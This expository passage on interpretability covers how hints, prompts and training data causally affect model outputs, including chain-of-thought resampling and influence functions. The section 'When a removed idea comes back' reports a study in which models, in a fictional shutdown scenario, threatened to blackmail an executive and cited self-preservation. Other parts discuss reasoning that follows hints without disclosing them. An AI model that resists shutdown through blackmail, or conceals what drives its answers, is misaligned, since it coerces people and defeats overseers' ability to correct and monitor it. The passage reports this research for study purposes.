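Multiplying edge weights only estimates mediated influence. To measure it, researchers can combine a prompt with text that the model wrote for a different prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the reasoning written for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are

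direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

mediated effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The total effect is p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c). It can differ from the sum of the other two effects, because a hint may have a larger or smaller effect when the reasoning already supports the same answer.

Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For the professor hint, the mediated effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for a small Gemma model. Most of the effect was generally direct when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, but most of it was mediated when black squares marked the suggested answer.

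Reasoning doesn't always have this much effect on the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited the intermediate structures that models produce before an answer. The edits affected the predictions, but the models didn't reliably base their answers on the edited content. Models that could solve a task directly tended to depend less on the intermediate structure. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer often stabilizes at a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

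A prompt can also affect how much a model writes. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant material in the prompt changed how many tokens models used to reason about the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B mentioned this material in its reasoning only to dismiss it. Scoring an existing reply can't reveal this effect, because the reply's length is fixed.

### One reply is one draw

To measure the effect of the prompt on what a model would write, we have to let it write new replies. A single new reply isn't enough. Suppose that a sentence in the prompt raises the probability of an answer from 0.4 to 0.6. If we run the model once with the sentence and once without it, there are three possible results:

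| Result of the two runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both give the answer, or neither does | 0.48 |
| Only the run with the sentence gives it | 0.36 |
| Only the run without the sentence gives it | 0.16 |

The sentence would seem to have no effect almost half the time, and the opposite effect 16% of the time. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so an effect of 0.2 would usually be clear. We would need about 800 runs of each prompt to detect an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors.

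How much a word matters also depends on how the program picks tokens. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's most probable next token is "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an earlier "and" lowers this to 8.5%, while "significant" stays at 12.1%. A program that always picks the most probable token would therefore switch from "complete" to "significant". If it sampled instead, "complete" would become only 5.9 percentage points less likely.

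Jiang and colleagues asked four models about words whose removal changed the most probable token in this way. In 10.7% to 79.7% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the models wrongly said that removing the word would make no difference. Asking a model which words mattered therefore can't replace testing what happens when they are removed. However, many of these changes in the most probable token may be between similar words and have no effect on the final answer.

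One reply can also mislead us about whether a model mentions what influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma with 16 replies but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Extra replies made little difference with the other hints.

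### Resampling a line of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used repeated sampling to measure the importance of each sentence in a chain of thought. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each sentence Sᵢ, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in its place, and they kept only the runs in which Tᵢ had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

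importance(Sᵢ) = KL(answers without Sᵢ ‖ answers with Sᵢ)

They also tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. By that measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. When the model could continue its reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. A likely reason is that once the model has chosen a plan, it does the calculation however it words the next sentence. Interruption attributes the change in the answer to the calculation, while resampling attributes it to the plan that led to the calculation.

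Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on the text after it. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the probabilities of the tokens already written after it changed. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but we also expect direct and total effects to differ.

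The number of runs limits the method. The average solution had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each would take about 14,400 runs, many of them thousands of tokens long. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying only the reasoning already written. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning once, records the change in the log-probability of every later sentence, and fits a linear formula to the results. A prompt of five sentences and a solution of 144 would need about 150 runs.

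On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did up to 15% to 30% better than the attention-blocking method, depending on the model, in a test that removed text. But it explains only why the model wrote the sentences it did, not how the reasoning might have gone if a sentence had been different.

The right measure also depends on the outcome we care about. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as the change in expected reward when the model takes that step. The reward can be 1 when the answer is correct, or 1 when it matches the original answer. If the original answer was wrong, a step that makes the model repeat it more often has a positive score when the reward is for matching, but may have a negative score when the reward is for correctness.

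### When a removed idea comes back

Resampling a sentence can underestimate its importance, because the model may express the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. They tested four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds evidence of the executive's affair. In some replies the models threatened blackmail, and the reasoning in those replies often included statements about self-preservation.

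Those statements were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important when a single sentence was replaced but its idea could reappear. Macar and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models, because their method only examines text.

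They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and ones copied from other replies had little effect on average. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This is a problem for experiments that edit reasoning by hand, because a small effect may only mean that the new text didn't fit.

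In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They copied the first sentence of the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. Over 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they added sentences, so no single sentence accounted for most of the effect. A heat map of the hinted prompt may therefore be incomplete, because by the end of the reasoning, the sentences already written can make the hinted answer likely even without the hint.

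### The prompt and what the model had learned

Even if we average over every possible reply, the prompt's effect is specific to one set of weights. Suppose a passage in the prompt states a fact, and we measure the probability of the correct answer with and without the passage. The invented numbers below are for two versions of a model, only one of which saw the fact in training.

| | With the passage | Without it | Removal effect |
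|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the training data | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Fact not in the training data | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The interaction between the passage and the training data is 0.03 − 0.87 = −0.84. This is the same kind of redundancy as stating a fact twice in a prompt, except that one copy is in the weights. A small effect from removing the passage therefore doesn't show that the model can't read the passage, or that it would ignore the passage if it hadn't learned the fact in training.

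Researchers can separate the two sources by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Zaman and Srivastava compared two such tests on reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it. The first replaces the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer depends on that text. The second keeps the prompt but adjusts the weights until the model has unlearned one step of the reasoning, then checks whether the model gives a different answer when it answers without written reasoning.

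For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning changed the answer for at least half of the testable examples in every combination of hint and dataset. The Gemma model was more sensitive to losing its written reasoning and less sensitive to unlearning, so the models differed in how much their answers depended on written reasoning or on knowledge in the weights. However, unlearning can also affect knowledge other than the targeted fact.

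A cleaner method, which takes much more computation, is to train a second model without the relevant data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with small models similar to GPT-2. They first tested grammar, such as the rule that allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". With 5.6 billion training tokens, the model trained on all the data preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. A model trained without sentences of this type preferred it in only 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

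Facts were harder to isolate. For each fact that the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every training sentence they found that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the entities was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that one. In models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model knew about 660 of the facts. The model trained on the filtered text lost 261 of these and gained some others, so it still knew about 400 facts without the sentences that seemed to teach them. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have inferred the facts from related ones.

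### Tracing an output to training examples

Retraining a large model without each training example in turn would be infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Influence functions estimate the result using gradients with respect to the weights. Let L be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. If we reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε, the new minimum satisfies

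∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Expanding this around θ*, where ∇L is zero, gives the change in the weights:

Δθ ≈ εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss. Removing the example completely corresponds to ε = 1/n. To find the effect on an output z′, we take the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of that output's loss. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the influence is

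I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

A positive value means that removing z would make z′ less likely, so z supported the output.

The formula estimates the effect of a complete removal from the effect of a tiny change, just as a gradient score for a token does. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², and the examples are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their average, 3, and H is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is ⅓ × (3 − 6) = −1, but the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the real change is −1.5. In this model, when we remove k of the n examples, the real change is n/(n − k) times the estimate. The error is negligible when we remove one example in a billion, but the real change is twice the estimate when we remove half the data.

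For a language model with 100 million weights, H has 10¹⁶ entries, so programs have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate this assumption and that the standard corrections change what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise describes the estimate for neural networks as an approximation of the "proximal Bregman response function". Roughly, this is the effect of adjusting the trained network to rely less on an example while keeping its weights and outputs close to their previous values. The result can differ from that of training a new model without the example.

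### Do influence functions find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions gave high scores to the sentences removed from their filtered models' training data. They selected test cases that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, so the removed sentences had made the difference. To isolate the relevant rule or fact, they ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct test sentence than an incorrect one.

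They compared three approximations of H. GradSim leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly, TrackStar estimates it from the correlations between gradient entries, and K-FAC breaks it into smaller matrices that are easier to invert. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

The results depended strongly on the task. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were of the target type. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while BM25, an ordinary search method that matches words, reached 100%. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35% with one set of training data and 26% with Wikipedia, but BM25 did worse.

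A highly ranked sentence outside the target group may still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", even though it contains no reflexive pronoun. In the grammar tests, most of the highly ranked sentences outside the target group had a partial connection like this. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one may have influenced the model, but the experiment didn't test the effect of removing them separately.

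Other high scores seem to come from the method. Most programs divide each gradient by its magnitude so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues think this also inflated the scores of short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Fragments without a full verb made up 22% of the top results for facts.

The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But they also describe earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. Influence functions can suggest which examples to investigate, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular document taught the model a fact.

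This uncertainty matters when people use the scores to assign blame or to pay the creators of training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, even if other methods give negative results. Choosing the method before seeing the scores or reporting the results of several methods would make this harder.
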